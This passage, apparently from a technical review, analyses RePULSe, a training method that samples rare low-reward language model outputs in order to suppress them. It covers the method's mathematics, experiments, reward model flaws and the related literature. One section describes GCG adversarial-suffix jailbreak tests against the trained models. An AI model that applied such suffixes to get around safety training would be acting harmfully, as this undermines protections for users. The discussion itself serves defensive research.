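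The tilted target keeps up this push only while the bad response makes up a large share of $\pi^-_\theta$. With a reward gap of one point and $\beta_- = 5$, the bad response's share at $p = 10^{-6}$ is 0.015%, and the suppression term adds $0.00003\eta$. At $\beta_- = 20$ the share is 99.8%, which restores nearly the full push. In general, suppression weakens once $p$ drops below about $\exp(-\beta_- \times \text{gap in reward})$.

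### The same update as a transformed reward

The suppression term can also be written as an average over the main model's own samples, with each response weighted by $\exp(-\beta_- r)/Z^-_\theta$. The whole update then has the same average as REINFORCE with a different reward:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \frac{\alpha\exp(-\beta_- r(x,y))}{Z^-_\theta(x)}$$

Zhao and colleagues derive this in an appendix, and it agrees with the objective above. High scores barely change, while low scores drop steeply. The penalty for the same response also grows as bad outputs become rarer, because $Z^-_\theta$ shrinks.

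The reward-transformation baseline drops $Z^-_\theta$, which differs between prompts, and uses $r - \alpha\exp(-\beta_- r)$. This replaces the logarithm of the average multiplier with the average, so the incentive to reduce a failure again fades as the failure becomes rarer. With a threshold and $\alpha = 0.1$, reducing a failure's probability from 10% to 5% improves the objective by 0.005, but reducing it from two in a million to one in a million improves it by only $10^{-7}$.

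The baseline also worked best with much weaker tilts, at strengths between 0.3 and 1, compared with 5 to 30 for RePULSe. This is probably because RePULSe's weights add up to one, whereas the baseline's penalty has no limit. At strength 5, a response with reward −5 would have a multiplier of about 72 billion.

A version of the baseline that subtracts a constant from every score below a threshold performed about as well in preliminary tests. The aim was to reduce outputs scoring below −5, and a threshold of −3 did this better than a threshold of −5. The appendix prints both thresholds without their minus signs. Zhao and colleagues suspect that training on moderately bad responses generalises to worse ones.

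Even if the full transformed reward has the same average gradient, training a proposal makes the useful samples appear more often. With five responses per prompt, the main model produces a one-in-a-million failure about once in 200,000 batches for that prompt. Under the threshold target with $\alpha = 0.1$, that single response would need a penalty of 100,000 to make up for all the batches without it. A proposal that regularly samples the failure can make the same average correction in small steps.

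### Where training would settle

With the KL penalty included, the best policy has a formula. For a fixed value of $Z^-$, the objective has the same maximum as ordinary KL-regularised training on $\tilde r$, so the stationary policy is again an exponential tilt of the base model:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\exp\left(\beta_+\left[r(x,y) - \frac{\alpha\exp(-\beta_- r(x,y))}{Z^*(x)}\right]\right)$$

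where $Z^*$ must equal the average of $\exp(-\beta_- r)$ under $\pi^*$ itself. Because $Z^*$ appears on both sides, we have to solve for it numerically. In the four-response example, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and both tilt strengths equal to 1, we can start from $\pi^+$, where the average multiplier is 0.211. Recomputing the policy and the average in turn gives 0.173, then 0.170, and it settles at 0.169.

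| Response | Reward | Penalty subtracted | Probability under π⁺ | Probability under π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 2 | 0.08 | 0.934 | 0.961 |
| Vague | 0 | 0.59 | 0.063 | 0.039 |
| Rude | −2 | 4.36 | 0.0028 | 0.00004 |
| Abusive | −6 | 238 | 0.0000005 | about 10⁻¹¹⁰ |

The rude response becomes about 70 times rarer. The average reward rises from 1.86 to 1.92, but the return falls by 0.008 because the policy moves further from the base model. Some loss is unavoidable because $\pi^+$ is the only policy with the highest return.

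Training with a stronger reward tilt instead would lower the return more. A tilt strength of 2.08 makes the rude response equally rare but lowers the return, measured with the original penalty, by 0.044. It also cuts the probability of the vague response to 0.8%.

RePULSe has a milder form of the same side effect. The vague response becomes less likely under $\pi^*$ even though it doesn't need to be suppressed. At this optimum, 77% of the samples from the low-reward target are helpful and 23% are vague, because a tilt of 1 is too weak for sampling to find the rare bad responses that remain.

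A stronger tilt does not remove the side effect. At $\beta_- = 5$, the target concentrates first on the abusive response, then on the rude one, and finally on the vague one, so only the helpful response remains at the exact optimum. Reducing $\alpha$ to 0.005 keeps the vague response at 5.8% and still eliminates the other two. Real training stops well short of these extremes, but the example is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' finding that a large $\alpha$ lowers the average return. They tried values from 0.003 to 1 and usually got the best results between 0.1 and 0.2.

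The threshold target would not suppress the vague response. With $\eta = -1$, eliminating the rude and abusive responses reduces the return by only 0.003, while $-\alpha\log\Pr[r < \eta]$ grows without limit. The optimum therefore gives both responses zero probability, but a softmax can only approach zero, so the suppression would never weaken.

The equation for $\pi^*$ can also have more than one solution. Suppose there are two responses, one good and one bad, the reward gap times $\beta_-$ is 20, and $\pi^+$ gives the bad response half the time. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta_+ = 1$, the bad response has a probability of 44% in one solution and close to zero in another, so training could stall at the first. If $\pi^+$ gives the bad response less than about 23% of the time, only the solution with a probability close to zero remains. The suppression term therefore suits failures that ordinary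 training has already made uncommon.

Zhao and colleagues found some indirect evidence that training approaches a stationary policy. In a small test with a KL penalty, they raised or lowered $\alpha$ during training, and the model's final behaviour depended almost entirely on the last value.

### Training on the worst outcomes

Other methods for reducing rare failures also replace the average reward with a measure of risk, most often CVaR, the average over the worst few per cent of outcomes. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to GPT-2. The method generates a batch of responses, keeps those with the lowest returns and runs PPO on them. At first it keeps the full batch, so that the model also learns from good responses, and then it gradually shrinks the share it keeps.

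On film reviews with strongly negative openings, this raised the average sentiment score of continuations from −1.16 with ordinary training to −0.44, while perplexity rose from 44.3 to 47.4. It also reduced toxicity on two other datasets. These results concern difficult prompts, because the batch mixes prompts and the tests average over the worst prompts. They do not measure how often a model gives a rare bad response to an ordinary prompt.

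*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu et al., 2026) applies CVaR separately to the responses to each prompt. A small network learns the reward threshold below which the worst fraction of responses falls. The policy takes the chosen fraction as an input, so users can adjust its caution without retraining. The responses still come from the policy being trained.

CVaR training can only address failures that the model produces often enough to sample. If the goal is to improve the worst 0.01% of responses, only one sample in 10,000 falls in that group. Choosing a larger group makes sampling easier but dilutes rare failures. A failure that occurs once in a million responses makes up only one in 10,000 of the worst 1%. According to Zhao and colleagues, earlier CVaR methods learned to sample bad outcomes only where researchers could calculate the right sampler or adjust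 the environment to cause those outcomes.

Pure worst-case training avoids the dilution but gives a language model no training signal, because a softmax gives every possible response some probability, so the lowest reward the model could receive stays the same throughout training. The entropic penalty approaches this worst case as $\beta_-$ grows, but at any finite $\beta_-$ it still depends on how likely each bad response is.

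Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare whole distributions of harm scores instead. They argue that a limit on average harm lets very safe responses offset rare, severely harmful ones, and they want the trained model to score lower than the original at every percentile. However, their practical constraint adds up the reductions at percentiles where harm has fallen and ignores the increases elsewhere, so a large improvement in ordinary responses could hide worse scores among the most harmful ones. They can give the most harmful responses more weight, but they also estimate that part of the distribution from the models' own samples.

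*Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) uses the same exponential weights as $\pi^-$, but applies them to losses on passages already in the training batch. This emphasises the hardest passages in the batch but can't supply failures missing from it. Among these methods, only RePULSe trains a separate model to generate the bad responses.

### Gradient ascent without a fixed list

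Many unlearning methods apply the same reversed imitation gradient as RePULSe, usually called gradient ascent, to a fixed forget set. Because the set is fixed, training can keep suppressing text the model has practically stopped producing, whereas RePULSe's samples change as the model changes.

The tilted target also provides a stopping point. If every response to a prompt scores the same, $\pi^-_\theta$ equals $\pi_\theta$ and the suppression gradient is zero on average, although individual samples still push the model in different directions. Gradient ascent on a fixed list has no such stopping point, so it needs another term or an early stop.

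An older concern is that a model might memorise text it is trained to avoid. In 2023, experiments with small Pythia models tested this with passwords that appeared only in penalised examples. After further training to repeat some of these passwords, one model gave the correct tokens of the passwords held out from that training about 13% more probability than chance. The risk seems smaller for RePULSe because its bad examples come from a copy of the model and mostly contain what the model already knows.

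### Where the removed probability goes

A more serious objection is that lowering the probability of one response doesn't determine which others gain. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a "squeezing effect", in which gradient ascent on an unlikely response moves probability to the most likely response and away from nearly all others. The effect is stronger when the penalised response is rarer, and RePULSe specifically penalises rare responses.

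The cause is the softmax. A gradient-ascent step against one response lowers its score and raises every other score in proportion to that response's probability, so the most likely response gains most. In the four-response example, one step of size 1 against the abusive response changes the base model as follows:

| Response | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 0.600 | 0.680 |
| Vague | 0.300 | 0.252 |
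| Rude | 0.099 | 0.068 |
| Abusive | 0.001 | 0.0002 |

The abusive response's probability falls by less than 0.1 percentage points, while the helpful one's rises by 8. This shift is harmless here because the most likely response is also the best. If the rude response had been the most likely, the same step would have increased its probability.

RePULSe's other terms should correct much of this. Squeezing favours responses that are already common, which the REINFORCE term samples most often, so ordinary training will push any that score badly back down. The KL penalty can preserve variety among equally good responses, which the reward can't do. In the formula for $\pi^*$, two responses with the same reward keep the ratio of probabilities they had under the base model, so the squeezing between them disappears at the optimum.

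Zhao and colleagues' sample outputs fit this account. In the two-token test without a KL penalty, the model typically completed "This man is a" with "member member" and "contributor contributor". With the penalty, its completions included "world leader" and "college professor". They attribute the repetition to a quirk of the toxicity classifier combined with the missing penalty, so the suppression term may have contributed little to it. They do not compare these outputs with those of ordinary training.

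In the larger tests, training seems to have shifted probability from harmful answers mainly to evasions and refusals. When asked about stealing cryptocurrency, SmolLM-135M-Instruct praised the question and said that, as a neutral AI, it had no personal experiences, while Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct declined to help. Both models still explained how to use a plunger. The few printed examples show no sign of a general collapse.

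In other training methods, however, rewarding good responses in the same update that penalizes bad ones does not always protect the good ones. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) studies GRPO, which compares several responses to the same prompt and makes the better ones more likely. It reports that penalizing wrong answers could leave the probability of correct answers almost unchanged, or even reduce it. *SPS* (2026) also reports squeezing and a loss of diversity in reinforcement learning.

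*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) recommends weakening the penalty once a rejected response becomes extremely unlikely, on the grounds that further suppression brings little benefit and can damage other responses. RePULSe is designed to keep suppressing such unlikely responses. The advice makes sense for DPO, whose loss depends only on the gap between preferred and rejected responses and can improve while both become less likely. RePULSe checks the main model's own samples at every step, so it can detect damage to other responses, but only if the reward falls or the main model moves away from the base model.

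## What the training experiments found

Zhao and colleagues tested RePULSe on three small language models. They compared it with PPO, ordinary REINFORCE, and REINFORCE on a transformed reward that penalises low scores more steeply. They also ran a version of RePULSe without the learned proposal. The paper plots its main results with 95% confidence intervals but doesn't state the values in its text, so this section mostly reports which method did better and only occasionally by how much.

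### The two-token test

In the smallest test, which used DistilGPT2, ordinary training soon stopped reducing the total probability of outputs containing any of 19 listed tokens. RePULSe kept reducing it throughout training, to a much lower final level. Average reward, which Zhao and colleagues estimated from 500 samples, was nearly identical for all the methods.

RePULSe did not lower average reward in this test, which is not very surprising. The test had no KL penalty, so the policy with the highest average reward produces no bad outputs, and maximizing reward doesn't conflict with avoiding them. Rare outputs also barely affect the average. An output with probability 1 in 10,000 that scores ten points below the rest lowers the average by only 0.001.

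An appendix repeats the test with a KL penalty, which forces some trade-off. With a penalty coefficient of 10 and three training runs per method, models trained with RePULSe were less likely to produce bad outputs than models trained with REINFORCE on the transformed reward, at similar average returns (reward minus the KL penalty). Coefficients of 0.1 and 1 gave essentially the same results as no penalty.

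The word list covers only part of what the proposal learned to produce. Near the end of training, its typical outputs included "member ass" and, in the runs with a KL penalty, "massive prick", but neither "ass" nor "prick" is on the list. Training never used the list, so the result at least shows that RePULSe's samples lowered the probability of bad words that nobody had specified.

### Two larger tests

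The other two tests used models that follow instructions and a wide range of prompts:

| | SmolLM test | Llama test |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
| Reward model | Deberta-v3-large-v2 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-1B |
| Longest response | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| KL penalty coefficient | 0.2 | 2 |
| Prompts × responses per batch | 50 × 5 | 20 × 4 |
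| Score that counts as bad | below −5 | below −7 |
| Training runs per setting | 10 | 5 |
| Held-out prompts × responses | 10,000 × 5 | 2,500 × 4 |
| Time per run | about 2 hours on 1 GPU | just over 4 hours on 4 GPUs |

Each test used 20,000 training prompts. Some were harmful requests from the ALERT safety benchmark, and the others were ordinary prompts from a public collection. Zhao and colleagues left out the longest prompts to save time and memory. The held-out prompts came from the same sources, so the results don't show how the trained models behave on a different kind of prompt.

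All methods drew the same total number of samples, but RePULSe also has to sample from its proposal, so it made two passes through the prompts while the baselines made four. In the SmolLM test, the baselines updated the main model 1,600 times and RePULSe 800 times. In the Llama test, the baselines updated it 4,000 times and RePULSe 2,000 times.

Counting samples slightly understates RePULSe's computation. Each response from the proposal is used to update both the proposal and the main model, so RePULSe does about 1.5 times as many gradient calculations as REINFORCE on the same number of samples. Generating text takes much longer than evaluating it, so the extra calculations probably don't change the comparison much.

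### Average return against bad outputs

A method that produces fewer bad outputs may also have a lower average return. Zhao and colleagues therefore ran each method with several settings and drew its Pareto frontier, the set of results that no other setting of the same method beats on both measures.

In the Llama test, RePULSe had the better tradeoff between return and the probability of bad output. In the SmolLM test, its claimed advantage was limited to lower probabilities of bad output, so a developer willing to accept more bad outputs for a higher return would have no clear reason to use it. The conclusions were similar when the share of bad outputs was replaced with CVaR, computed over the worst 0.01% of responses for SmolLM and the worst 0.3% for Llama.

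A second comparison cut the baselines from four passes to two, so that every method made the same number of updates to the main model. RePULSe's advantage grew, and its frontiers were now clearly better in both tests. This comparison favours RePULSe because it draws twice as many samples in total. The baselines' frontiers were only modestly better with four passes than with two, so RePULSe gave up little in the first comparison by making half as many updates.

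The frontiers' confidence intervals may be too narrow. They come from bootstrapping, which resamples the results many times and measures how much the average varies. If the resampling was over training runs, as seems likely, five runs allow only 126 different resamples, and bootstrapping so few runs tends to understate the uncertainty. The frontiers may also look better than they are, because they were built by picking the best of many noisy results. This could favor RePULSe, which has more settings to adjust than ordinary REINFORCE, but the search was coarse for every method, and the transformed-reward baseline also had a strength and a weight to tune.

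### How rare the measured failures were

The argument for RePULSe is based on failures as rare as one in a million, but the two larger tests measured much more common ones. Zhao and colleagues looked at the lowest-scoring 0.01% of responses in the SmolLM test and 0.3% in the Llama test, choosing these cutoffs so that the responses would score about as low as those they counted as bad. This suggests that very roughly 1 in 10,000 responses were bad in the SmolLM test and 3 in 1,000 in the Llama test.

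At those rates, one evaluation of a trained SmolLM model would contain about 5 bad responses, and one of a Llama model about 30. That is enough to compare methods after averaging over several runs, but the samples are far too small to measure one-in-a-million failures. Ten SmolLM runs, with 500,000 responses in total, would contain about 0.5 such failures on average. Only the two-token test could measure probabilities that small, because it calculated them exactly.

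Zhao and colleagues used RePULSe's proposal distribution only for training and measured the results with ordinary samples. It might have helped with measurement too, as Angell and colleagues used a proposal distribution to estimate rates of harmful answers. The estimates might have been noisy, but they would have been a start on measuring the failures that RePULSe is meant to reduce.

### Separating the sampling from the loss

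The version without the learned proposal keeps the suppression term but reweights the main model's own responses. If the suppression term alone accounted for the full method's performance, this version should perform about as well.

RePULSe had a better frontier than the version without a learned proposal when both drew the same number of samples, even though that version made twice as many updates to the main model. RePULSe was also ahead when both made the same number of updates. The first result can't be due to more training, and neither result can be due to a different loss, so the learned proposal must account for much of the benefit.

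A preliminary test in an appendix supports the same conclusion. Zhao and colleagues kept the proposal but changed the loss, weighting each bad sample by how far its reward fell below the main model's average for that prompt. This performed about the same as the plain suppression term, even though it would no longer suppress good responses that the proposal produced by accident. They think the change made little difference because the importance weights already give good responses very little influence.

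The loss still matters somewhat, since the first attempt used a baseline that rewarded moderately bad responses, and it failed. But the choice seems to make little difference among losses that lower the probability of all the bad samples. The paper doesn't discuss whether the suppression term helps at all without a proposal, compared with ordinary REINFORCE, so the experiments don't fully show where the gain comes from.

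Several additions brought no improvement:

- They raised or lowered the tilt strength during training. They suspect that this has much the same effect as changing the proposal's learning rate.
- They raised or lowered the weight of the suppression term during training.
- They combined RePULSe with the transformed reward, which in effect penalises low scores twice.

### The tilt strengths and the rule for a trained model

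Under the rule for tilting a fully trained model, samples are worse than the base model's only when $\beta_-$ exceeds $\beta_+$. In the SmolLM test that threshold is 5, the low end of the range that generally worked best.

The rule predicts a sharp change just above that point. For two responses whose rewards differ by ten points, the target at $\beta_- = 5$ gives the same relative probability as the base model. At $\beta_- = 6$, the probability of the worse response relative to the better one is about 22,000 times what it is under the base model. This fits the paper's remark that RePULSe improved the SmolLM frontier at higher values of $\beta$. But the remark only weakly supports the rule, because a stronger tilt also concentrates on worse responses when the model is only partly trained.

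In the Llama test $\beta_+$ was only 0.5, so even $\beta_- = 1$ would have passed the rule's minimum.

The rule can't be applied to the main two-token test because, without a KL penalty, $\beta_+$ is effectively infinite and no finite $\beta_-$ could exceed it. RePULSe still worked because the model never reached the optimum, and the target depends on how much probability the model still gives to bad outputs.

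### Adversarial suffixes

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the trained models were harder to attack. They used GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), an automated attack that adds a short string of tokens to a harmful request and adjusts the string until the model becomes more likely to begin a compliant answer. They then sampled 1,000 responses to the altered request and counted the attack as successful if at least one scored below the threshold for a bad output.

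RePULSe appeared to lower the success rate in the SmolLM test. In the Llama test, it did so only when the suppression term had a larger weight, which also tends to reduce the average return.

This is weak evidence, because the test covers only ten prompts, all chosen by hand. For any one trained model, the success rate can change only in steps of ten percentage points. Repeating the test on more training runs shows how much the models vary, but not how the result would change with other prompts.

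The success criterion also makes it hard to tell what improved. A model that gives a bad response once in 1,000 attempts will fail this test 63% of the time, and one that does so once in 10,000 attempts will fail it 10% of the time. If RePULSe makes bad responses ten times rarer both with and without a suffix, the attack success rate will drop even though the suffix is just as effective as before. A matching test without suffixes would help show whether the suffixes became less effective or bad responses became rarer overall, but the paper doesn't describe one.

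### Training that is far from finished

The most important limitation is probably that both larger tests trained the models almost to convergence, the point at which further updates bring little improvement. Zhao and colleagues chose fairly high KL penalties so that training would converge sooner, since a strong penalty keeps the best policy close to the base model.

With lower penalties, RePULSe could still beat baselines that made the same number of passes. But at equal computation, where the baselines made twice as many passes, the earlier result reversed and RePULSe fell far short. When the main model still has a lot to learn, ordinary updates help more than searching for rare failures.

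The researchers expect RePULSe to come out ahead eventually in these settings too, given enough computation, because it did so without any KL penalty in the two-token test. Extrapolating from a two-token completion to a real assistant is a big step. Many developers now train with weak KL penalties or none, so the unfavourable result may be closer to current practice than the favourable one. A sensible way to use RePULSe might be to start with ordinary training and add the proposal once progress slows, though the researchers did not report testing this schedule.

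### Longer responses and larger models

Twenty tokens is about one sentence, so a test at that length mostly measures whether a model begins to comply. In the printed SmolLM examples, the proposal's answer to a question about stealing a car ends just before listing the methods. Responses of 100 tokens get further, but a failure that develops late in a long answer or over several turns of a conversation could not occur in either test.

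Longer responses also make the sampling harder. Yang and colleagues point out that differences between a proposal and the model it imitates accumulate from token to token, so moderate mismatches at several steps can produce an enormous importance weight. If the proposal gives each token of a response 5% too little probability, each step multiplies the weight by about 1.05. The weight is then about 2.7 times too large after 20 tokens, 130 times after 100, and $10^{21}$ times after 1,000. This is close to a worst case, because errors in both directions would partly cancel. But with only four or five responses per prompt, a single large weight is enough for one response to dominate the update.

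In the examples, RePULSe's proposal gave harmful answers to harmful requests but tended towards nonsense on ordinary prompts. When asked about the health benefits of drinking water, the Llama proposal ended up listing metals in urine. If most prompts in a larger training run are ordinary, much of the extra sampling could go towards suppressing nonsense that a well-trained model hardly ever produces.

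### Evidence from 2026

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published an independent replication of RePULSe or a test on a larger model. The work required probably doesn't explain this, since Zhao and colleagues released their code, data and exact commands, and one SmolLM run takes about two hours on a single GPU. A full replication would need many such runs but would still be small by the standards of the field.

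Related work supports the general idea of sampling rare failures deliberately. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) studies how many labelled responses it takes to correct a reward model that mistakenly favours rare bad outputs. In the paper's simple setting, there is one good output and $K$ bad ones, and the base model produces a bad one with probability $\varepsilon$. Sampling from the base model takes on the order of $\frac{K}{\varepsilon}\log K$ labels, while sampling from a distribution designed to cover the bad outputs takes only about $K\log K$. The difference grows as the failures become rarer.

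An experiment on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, came close to this prediction. About 3% of the model's responses were bad. Collecting a label for every possible answer took more than 14,000 draws from the base model and about 450 from the designed distribution, or about 31 times fewer, close to the factor of 33 suggested by the theory. This experiment used a different sampler for a different purpose, and bad outputs were far more common than one in a million. It is evidence for RePULSe's way of finding bad outputs, but it doesn't test whether suppressing them works in a larger model.

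## When low reward is not the same as undesired

Every method that uses a contrastive policy assumes that the lowest-scoring responses are the ones people most want to avoid. The policy is useful only if this assumption roughly holds.

### Four responses that a score can misplace

Suppose a user asks for help with something dangerous, and the model has six possible responses. The rewards in this invented example include several mistakes that a reward model could plausibly make:

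| Response | Base probability | Reward | Probability under π⁻, β = 1 | Probability under π⁻, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct refusal, scored as unhelpful | 0.600 | −1 | 60% | 2.3% |
| Safe alternative | 0.288 | 1 | 3.9% | 0.02% |
| Polite, detailed, dangerous answer | 0.100 | 2 | 0.5% | 0.0009% |
| Gibberish | 0.010 | −4 | 20% | 15% |
| Crude threat | 0.001 | −6 | 15% | 83% |
| Harmful answer of an unfamiliar kind | 0.001 | 0 | 0.04% | 0.0005% |

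The polite dangerous answer is the most serious problem, since users would get it one time in ten, but $\pi^-$ hardly ever produces it, and raising $\beta$ makes $\pi^-$ produce it even less often. This kind of error is realistic because, as Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *BSO*, the most helpful response to a dangerous prompt is often the most unsafe one, so data that teach helpfulness can reward harmful responses.

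At $\beta = 1$, the correct refusal makes up most of the samples, so a suppression term would teach the model to refuse less often. Raising $\beta$ to 2 fixes this only because gibberish and threats score even lower than the refusal. Without those two responses, refusals would make up 99% of the samples at $\beta = 2$.

Gibberish is undesirable, so suppressing it does no harm, but it mostly wastes effort.

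The reward model has no relevant comparisons for the unfamiliar harmful answer, so its score could fall almost anywhere. Even small changes to familiar text can make its scores unreliable. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) tested reward models on responses with misspelled or capitalised harmful words, repeated phrases and padding. Training the models on examples of their own mistakes made them more robust to such changes on average, which suggests that the original preference data had not covered these changes well.

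### Why the lowest scores are the least reliable

Preference data usually compare plausible responses, because people label what a reasonably good model writes. Few pairs compare gibberish with a threat, or one appalling answer with another.

The Bradley-Terry loss also barely constrains how low a bad score should be. If a response loses a comparison by five points, the model already gives the observed choice a probability of 99.3%, and the loss is 0.0067. Widening the gap to ten points reduces the loss by less than 0.007, so training has little effect on which gap the model learns. But at $\beta = 5$, scoring the losing response five points lower multiplies its weight under $\pi^-$ by $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion.

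In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models separated high-scoring answers more finely than low-scoring ones. One model gave "pathologist" a score of −9.25, close to "killers" at −9.31 and "Hitler" at −9.50. At $\beta = 5$, the tilt would favour "Hitler" over "pathologist" by a factor of only 3.5.

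The reward models also systematically gave low scores to references to identity groups, including "Black people", "Jews" and "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues suggest that this may be a side effect of training for harmlessness. One-word answers to an odd question differ greatly from normal use, but they found similar biases in longer sequences. A suppression term based on these scores could teach a model to avoid mentioning minorities at all.

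Even when errors are equally common at every score, selecting low-scoring responses also selects negative errors. The reward can be written as $r = V + X$, where $V$ is the response's true quality and $X$ is the error. If the two are independent and normally distributed with standard deviations $\sigma_V$ and $\sigma_X$, the tilt lowers the average of $V$ by $\beta\sigma_V^2$ and the average of $X$ by $\beta\sigma_X^2$. Error therefore accounts for a fifth of the drop in average reward when $\sigma_X$ is half of $\sigma_V$, and for half of the drop when they are equal.

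Independent errors still do fairly little harm to the tilted policy. The multiplier factors into $\exp(-\beta V)\exp(-\beta X)$, so if $Z^-$ is finite, true quality has exactly the same distribution under $\pi^-$ as it would with a perfect reward model. The errors only make sampling harder. Errors cause serious problems when they depend on the kind of response, as in the table above, or when they have very heavy tails.

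### Heavy-tailed errors with the sign reversed

Kwa and colleagues proved their results for policies optimized for high reward. Applying their theorems to $-r$ gives results for policies optimized for low reward, where the low tail matters instead of the high one.

If the base model's rewards have a heavy low tail, a policy can have an arbitrarily low average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the base model in KL divergence. If the heavy tail comes from the reward model's error and true quality has a light tail, such a policy's average true quality is also close to the base model's, despite its low reward. This holds even if error and quality are not independent.

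The proof works by slightly raising the probability of extremely low scores. For example, suppose the probability of a reward below $-s$ is $s^{-3}$ for large $s$. Raising the probability of a reward below −1,000 from $10^{-9}$ to 1% lowers the average reward by at least 10, at a KL divergence of about 0.15. Raising the probability of a reward below −1,000,000 to only $10^{-5}$ also lowers the average by at least 10, but at a KL divergence of about 0.0003. The KL penalty therefore can't keep a search for low reward focused on responses that are actually bad.

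The tilted $\pi^-$ does not exist in this idealised case. It does exist for a real model, but a strong tilt would concentrate it on the most extreme scoring errors.

The threshold version has a similar weakness. Suppose the reward model's error is independent of true quality. If the error's low tail is sufficiently heavier than that of true quality, then as $\eta$ falls, the average true quality of responses scoring below $\eta$ approaches that of ordinary responses. If the error's low tail is lighter than any exponential, as with normal errors, and true quality has no lower limit, then lowering $\eta$ selects worse and worse responses.

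Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real errors probably aren't independent of quality, and they give an example in which light tails alone are not enough. Let true quality be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Responses within one standard deviation of average get a normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, while the rest get no error. The reward model is unbiased at every level of quality. But about one response in 800 scores below −6, and only about one in 1.3 million of those is truly that bad. Their average true quality is −0.4. (The paper gives zero as the limiting average for extreme scores. With the sign reversed the limit is in fact −1, but the extremes still consist of mediocre responses.)

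In a simulation in the same paper, the researchers drew up to 65,536 values, each the sum of a true quality and an error, and kept the one with the highest total. With normal errors, its true quality kept rising with the number of draws. In five of six cases with heavier-tailed errors, it rose at first and began to fall after roughly 100 to 1,000 draws. With the signs reversed, a search for bad responses would first find worse ones, then increasingly ordinary ones as the search became more extreme. The strongest tilt or lowest threshold may therefore not yield the worst outputs.

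How much of this applies to current reward models is uncertain, since the paper's targeted search for extreme scores looked only for high ones.

### How Zhao and colleagues chose −5 and −7

Zhao and colleagues counted an output as bad if its reward fell below a cutoff, $\eta$. In the SmolLM test, the reward model's scores ranged from about −7 to 7, mostly between −5 and 5, so they set $\eta = -5$. In the Llama test, which used a different reward model, scores usually ranged from about −10 to 10, and they set $\eta = -7$. They chose these values after reading outputs and finding that most of those below the cutoff were egregiously bad.

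They admit that cutoffs this low miss some undesirable outputs. Higher cutoffs would have counted more nonsense and irrelevant text as undesirable, since such text usually scored low but not below the cutoffs they used. They don't report how often either cutoff misclassifies a response. No cutoff would catch a harmful answer that the reward model scores highly.

The published examples are mostly reassuring about refusals. The low-reward proposals complied with harmful requests and the trained models mostly did not, so the reward models seem to have scored refusals above compliance on these prompts. However, the examples are few, and the requests are plainly harmful.

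On ordinary prompts, low reward matched harm less closely. The Llama proposal's instructions for using a plunger were nearly normal, apart from an optional caulk gun "for cleaning the back of the plunger". The SmolLM proposal described water as a natural alternative to traditional medications, which could mislead someone but is far from abuse.

Counting every response below the cutoff as the same kind of failure also hides large differences in how much harm they could do. In the attack tests, one Llama response below −7 began to explain how to inject heroin, and another suggested calling vegans "con artists". A SmolLM response below −5 listed tetracycline, an antibiotic, among vaccines that permanently modify DNA.

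### One reward model as trainer and judge

The two larger tests used the same reward model to train the language model and to evaluate the results. Its scores determined the average return, the count of bad outputs, the CVaR and whether an attack succeeded. This is a fair way to test whether RePULSe makes low-scoring outputs rarer, but it can't show whether undesired outputs became rarer by the same amount.

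Suppose a model produces 100 harmful responses in a large sample, and the reward model scores 60 of them below the cutoff. Training cuts those 60 to 6 and leaves the other 40 unchanged. The reduction measured with the reward model is 90%, but the actual reduction is 54%. If training also made high-scoring harmful responses more common, the actual reduction would be smaller.

The word list in the two-token test came closer to an independent check, but it could not judge a full response.

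In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to summarise posts and had a larger language model judge its summaries against human ones. When trained with an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty, the small model won 40.2% of comparisons, but without the penalty it won only 7.2%. PPO was maximising the reward model's score in both cases, so that score alone would probably have made the model trained without the penalty look better.

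For RePULSe, an independent judge would need to evaluate responses across the whole range of scores. Judging only those below −5 or −7 would reveal false alarms but miss harmful responses that scored well. The judge should also be trained on different data where possible, since two models trained on the same preferences may make the same mistakes. People could check a smaller sample to estimate the judge's error rate.

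### Separate labels for harm

The most direct remedy for polite dangerous answers and underrated refusals is to score harm separately from helpfulness. Safe RLHF, an earlier method, trains a second model, called a cost model, for this purpose. Nguyen and colleagues use a label $s$ that is 1 for unsafe responses and 0 for safe ones, and subtract a penalty from the helpfulness reward:

$$r_{\text{safe}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - C\,s(x,y)$$

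Suppose a dangerous answer has a helpfulness reward of 3 and a refusal has a reward of −3. A contrastive policy built from $r$ alone multiplies the odds of the refusal over the dangerous answer by $e^{6\beta}$. Subtracting $C = 10$ from the dangerous answer's reward lowers it to −7, and the policy then multiplies the odds of the dangerous answer over the refusal by $e^{4\beta}$.

Nguyen and colleagues trained models of 0.5 and 3 billion parameters on about 27,000 labelled pairs, and reported that their method balanced safety and helpfulness consistently better than earlier methods. They did not build a contrastive policy, so their results only indirectly support using separate labels.

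Yes-or-no labels also don't show which unsafe response is worse. The training method drops pairs in which both responses are unsafe, on the grounds that a safe policy should produce neither. That makes sense for $\pi^+$, but $\pi^-$ depends heavily on such comparisons. A graded harm score would suit $\pi^-$ better, though any harm classifier can miss kinds of harm that its training data lack.

### Pessimistic rewards, ensembles and limits

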